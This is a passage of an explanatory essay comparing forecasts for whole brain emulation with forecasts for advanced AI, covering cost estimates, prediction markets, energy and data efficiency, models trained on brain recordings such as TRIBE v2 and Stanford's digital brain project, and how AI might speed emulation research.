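| Human | late 2040s | tens of billions | late 2060s to late 2090s | hundreds of billions |

Schons assumes an intermediate level of detail. He thinks an emulation needs a wiring diagram, some types of cell other than neurons, hormones and similar systems that change how neurons respond, and connections that change with experience. He doesn't ask for every protein. He expects researchers to pool data from many animals or people, so the first emulations would represent a typical brain. He gives no date for copying a particular person, which he considers even more speculative.

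His budget for a human emulation depends on large price cuts. He estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices, more than he allows for the entire emulation.

A lack of data is more likely to delay these projects than a lack of computing power. According to Schons, a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as a worm has, yet researchers still can't emulate a worm. To emulate a mouse, they would also have to infer the activity of the many neurons they can't record.

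In May 2026 the Allen Institute also estimated that emulating a fly or zebrafish was three to eight years away, and that emulating a human was probably a few decades away. This estimate isn't independent of the 2025 report, which the institute's researcher Anton Arkhipov co-wrote. The institute expects a human emulation to need an entire data centre and an unprecedented amount of money, and warns that the data might still have gaps.

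Past forecasts in neuroscience give some idea of how far to trust these. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) checked the predictions in a book of essays from 2014. The Allen Institute delivered the large catalogues of the brain's cells and connections it had planned, but the Human Brain Project failed to deliver its simulations, which depended on details nobody could yet measure. Mineault concludes that a detailed roadmap usually succeeds if it has a budget and an organisation behind it. Schons has a roadmap, but his $100 million budget is only proposed.

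*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, broadly accepts his dates. It puts current spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. Its author worked with the AI model Claude, which wrote most of the appendices, and calls the calculations rough.

The memo assumes neurons with five compartments each and Hodgkin-Huxley channels. Running a human brain at this level would take about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly because the program needs 3 to 5 petabytes of memory. At $2 per chip per hour, an hour of thought at normal speed would cost $40,000. In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* (2019) was about $13,500, but the middle half of the estimates ran from $400 to $684,000.

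The memo describes learning as the greatest uncertainty and argues that it may need much more molecular detail than moment-to-moment thinking does. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, whereas small chemical changes can alter learning and mood. For example, benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore seem normal at first and then drift from the original, like a person on long-term medication.

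To find the right rules, researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and then destroy them to measure how their molecules had changed. The memo's estimate is about $100 million for a million such measurements and $5 billion to $10 billion for a hundred million. Nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need, so the budget for a human emulation could be badly wrong even if mapping becomes cheap.

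### What forecasting sites expect

In October 2025, 173 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus' page *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) gave a median date of November 2073 for the first full emulation of a human brain, with a range from 2042 to 2207. On the page's main question, 434 forecasters together gave a 1 per cent chance that emulation would be the first route to human-level digital intelligence.

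Forecasts for a worm depend heavily on the standard of success. Metaculus' *Will a exascale volume of connectome be mapped* (2021) lists a 33 per cent chance that researchers will upload a worm to the satisfaction of top computational neuroscientists before 2030. But ten forecasters gave a median of 2063 for a worm model that reproduces all its behaviour with at least 90 per cent accuracy. That is only ten years before the median date for a human brain, which would be remarkably little time to go from 300 neurons to 86 billion. The two groups probably had different standards in mind.

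*Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, is more explicit about detail. It requires a scan of at least 90 per cent of a person's synapses, neurons and glia, with the relevant molecular details, and a program that preserves memory and personality. In December 2025 traders gave this a 10 per cent chance before 2040. In August 2025 they gave another Manifold question, *Human whole brain emulation before 2100?*, an 80 per cent chance. That question resolves to yes only if more than three quarters of philosophers of mind agree that the person's identity survived, so even a technically perfect emulation could fail to qualify. Both markets had few traders, and a combined probability doesn't show what budget or obstacles they had in mind.

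### Forecasts for AI

AI forecasters define their milestones by the work a system can do, however it works inside. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published new forecasts for the AI Futures Project, a research group. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They considered different milestones:

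| Milestone | What the AI must do | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | be so good at AI research that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI | likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | beat top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
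| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 80 per cent before 2100; if it arrives, median 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |

The 2027 forecast relies heavily on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November. Most of the trends they extended pointed to 2027, but the trend in how much staff say AI helps them pointed to mid-2028. They assume nobody deliberately slows development,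 and they hadn't worked out why their earlier model was wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens this century, the experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't, the experts' overall median is the date when their conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent. They gave a conditional probability of 75 per cent by 2065, so linear interpolation puts the overall median at about 2057.

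Recent experience favours earlier dates for AGI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to expect AGI before 2050, but it doesn't establish that AI will outperform every expert by 2028.

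AI nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast within three weeks of the start of the survey. When the survey began on 20 April 2026, the best AI model could complete software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. The experts expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours. If METR's estimate is right, by November AI was doing enough research to speed up AI development.

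These AI systems have no ion channels, neuropeptides or simulated genes. Their success is strong evidence that many intellectual abilities don't need a brain's molecular detail, but it isn't evidence about how much detail a copy of a person would need.

Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is slightly earlier than the panel's median date for AGI, but it depends on a series of successes in fish, mice and humans, and on money that nobody has committed. AI companies already have the money and a method that works, so the 1 per cent chance on Metaculus that emulation comes first seems about right.

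### Where biology may still help AI

Brains still have advantages over AI in energy use, learning from little data, learning throughout life and controlling a body. If AI progress slows in any of these, engineers may have more to learn from biology.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. According to the LessWrong memo, one running copy of a leading AI model needs an estimated 8 to 16 H100 chips. Each chip can draw about 700 watts, so the copy uses roughly 6 to 11 kilowatts, although it can serve many people at once. The Allen Institute suggests that the brain could guide the design of AI that uses less energy.

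However, adding biological detail to a program increases its energy use. The 20,000 chips for a human emulation would draw up to 14 megawatts, 700,000 times as much as the brain itself. Much of a brain's efficiency may come from moving less data, which is how Wu and colleagues explained the value of dendrites. Engineers can reduce data movement in chips and networks without simulating proteins.

Children need far less language than AI models do. DeepSeek-V3 trained on roughly 100,000 times as many tokens as the words a child hears by age 13. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* describes the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to find more efficient ways to learn by training language models on about as many words as a child hears.

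The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap between children and AI models, because a child also sees, touches and asks questions, and inherits a brain shaped by evolution. After its initial training, an AI model can also adapt with little data. For example, a 2026 model from Meta can improve its predictions of a new person's brain activity after an hour of recordings. A company also has to train a model only once before copying it, so the amount of data it needs matters most in subjects where little data exists.

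The connections in most AI models stop changing once training ends. These models can work around this by keeping notes and earlier steps of a task in their input, but they don't build up skills as an animal does. In a February 2026 lecture at Stanford, *Using Embodied Agents to Reverse-Engineer Natural Intelligence*, Nayebi listed lifelong learning among the things that animals do and engineers have yet to achieve.

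Memory depends on chemistry inside the synapse, which may be the best argument for studying the brain's molecules. Biologists don't yet know the rules by which synapses change, but once someone finds a useful rule, an engineer could probably express it in a few equations and leave out the chemistry.

Nayebi's list also includes adaptive control of movement. He illustrated AI's weak grasp of the physical world with videos from February 2024, which are old for this field, though robots still lag behind people at many physical jobs. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that AI designers should copy three features of animals: constant feedback from the senses, bodies whose mechanics help control movement, and brains divided into specialised modules. Engineers can copy all three without modelling ion channels. Eon's simulated fly already walks using trained software, although walking in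 a simulation is easier than handling unfamiliar objects in a kitchen.

### Models trained to predict brain recordings

A third group of researchers neither rebuilds the brain from its cells nor ignores it. They train artificial networks to predict recordings of brain activity, much as a language model learns to predict text. Suppose a person sees or hears a stimulus s, and a scanner records the response r. The network produces a prediction f(s), and training adjusts its connections to make the total error

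Σ (r − f(s))²

as small as possible over many stimuli. The network's units don't have to correspond to neurons, so the researchers don't need a connectome. The result is a simulation, not an emulation.

Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes a model of the mouse visual cortex by Andreas Tolias and colleagues. They trained it on neural activity recorded while mice watched action films, and it could predict how neurons would respond to new images and videos.

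In March 2026, Meta released TRIBE v2, a model that predicts human brain activity (Meta AI, *Introducing TRIBE v2*). According to The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with a group's brain activity on the cleanest recordings. That accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation, though some of the rest is noise that no model could predict. TRIBE v2 also predicted the average response of a new group of people better than most individual members' own recordings did. When researchers repeated classic experiments on the model, it roughly reproduced the locations of areas that respond to faces, places and written words.

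The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* explains why such a model can work for people whose data it wasn't trained on. Large groups of neurons tend to be active together in patterns that are similar across individuals and often across related tasks. A network can learn these patterns from many pooled recordings, even if each covers different neurons.

On 2 November 2026 Stanford University announced a much larger attempt. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people over five years. The investor Mark Stevens, his wife Mary and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are paying for it, and Stanford won't disclose the amount.

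Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes two kinds of recording. A powerful magnetic resonance scanner will measure blood flow and oxygen to within about a millimetre. Wearable sensors will detect the brain's magnetic fields, which show the timing of activity to the millisecond but its location less precisely. The team will record each person with one method and then the other. In the first of ten campaigns, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, answer questions from memory and describe what they experienced. Researchers will then test the model on conditions that weren't used to build it, on other laboratories' data, and against simpler models.

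The team hopes that a model forced to match both kinds of recording, as well as people's behaviour, will reveal activity in finer detail than either method can measure. It calls this the super-resolution hypothesis. This is difficult because a cubic millimetre of human cortex can contain some 16,000 neurons, and different patterns of firing can have the same average. For example, two neurons firing at rates of 10 and 0 have the same average as two firing at 5 and 5. Varied stimuli and precise timing can rule out some possibilities, but activity can remain ambiguous even when researchers know all the wiring, which Stanford's team won't. The researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing the model's predictions with recordings from electrodes in patients who need brain surgery.

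Zanichelli and colleagues gave brain scans little space in their 2025 report because scans can't distinguish individual neurons or spikes. Stanford's data therefore can't replace a connectome in an emulation. The phrase "digital twin" is also misleading if it suggests a copy of one person. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses it for a recreation of a single brain that can learn and adapt like the original, which is a much higher standard.

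Neuroscientists also disagree about whether accurate predictions will help them understand the brain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford, Neuralink and others are building predictive models of the brain, in some cases with tens of millions of dollars. Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether these models can explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation has to include the body. Brunton had already shown that the right behaviour can come from the wrong mechanism, by making a simulated fly walk with a worm's connectome.

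Researchers can still learn from experimenting on a predictive model. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, acknowledges that engineers didn't build AI systems to explain the brain, but proposes altering them and studying the effects, as biologists do with flies and mice. Researchers could try thousands of images on a model and then show people only the most informative ones. Switching off part of the model to predict the effect of a brain injury is riskier, because the prediction holds only if that part corresponds to something in the brain.

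I expect the models to help most with questions about which stimuli activate which brain areas, and least with questions about molecules. Drugs change receptors, which a model trained only on healthy people's scans does not represent.

### Whether advanced AI would bring emulation sooner

If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI will be able to work on brain emulation long before Schons's human project begins. It would speed up the computing steps most. Systems better than PATHFINDER could trace neurons with almost no human help. AI could also fit models to data, infer molecular properties from images, and choose the experiments that would best distinguish between models.

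Imaging takes physical equipment, but spending more on microscopes can shorten it. With five times as many microscopes as the Wellcome Trust assumed, imaging a mouse brain would take about one year instead of five. The LessWrong memo estimates that 16,000 light microscopes could image a human brain in a year using expansion microscopy. The parts would cost $1 billion to $2 billion, and preparing the tissue would take 1,000 to 2,000 full-time workers or equivalent robots. The estimate assumes that engineers can combine the best tissue preparation with much faster optics. At LICONN's present speed, the job would take about 900,000 microscopes.

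Some steps take a fixed amount of time however much money or intelligence is available. The memo estimates that each block of tissue needs four or five days of chemical treatment and imaging. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before researchers can use them to study learning. Researchers would also want to emulate at least one mouse before scanning a person, because scanning destroys the brain and they couldn't go back to label an important protein they had missed.

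The memo estimates that even a superintelligent AI would need at least six months in total, and more likely over a year, to produce a human emulation, with about $10 billion of equipment. Schons is more sceptical. He expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, many of which require laboratory skills that take people years to learn.

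Forecasters on Metaculus are more sceptical still. In November 2025, they gave a 1 per cent chance that human mind uploading will have happened by five years after AGI (will_aldred, 2024). This is compatible with the memo, which estimates how quickly a superintelligent AI could do the work if somebody paid for it. AGI might be much less capable than a superintelligent AI, and its owners may have little reason to build an emulation. By the memo's figures, an hour of emulated thought would cost at least 40 times as much as an hour of a well-paid professional's time, and AI would be cheaper than either.

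A human emulation is therefore possible in the 2030s if AI becomes superintelligent soon and people want one for medicine, research or survival. Emulating a typical brain for a few minutes would be easier than making a copy of a particular person that keeps learning for years. In the memo's forecast, an emulation runs at up to about five times normal speed, so a year of its experience would take at least ten weeks to simulate. To check that it had learned as a living brain would, researchers would also need a year of observations from a living animal or person, which AI can't shorten.
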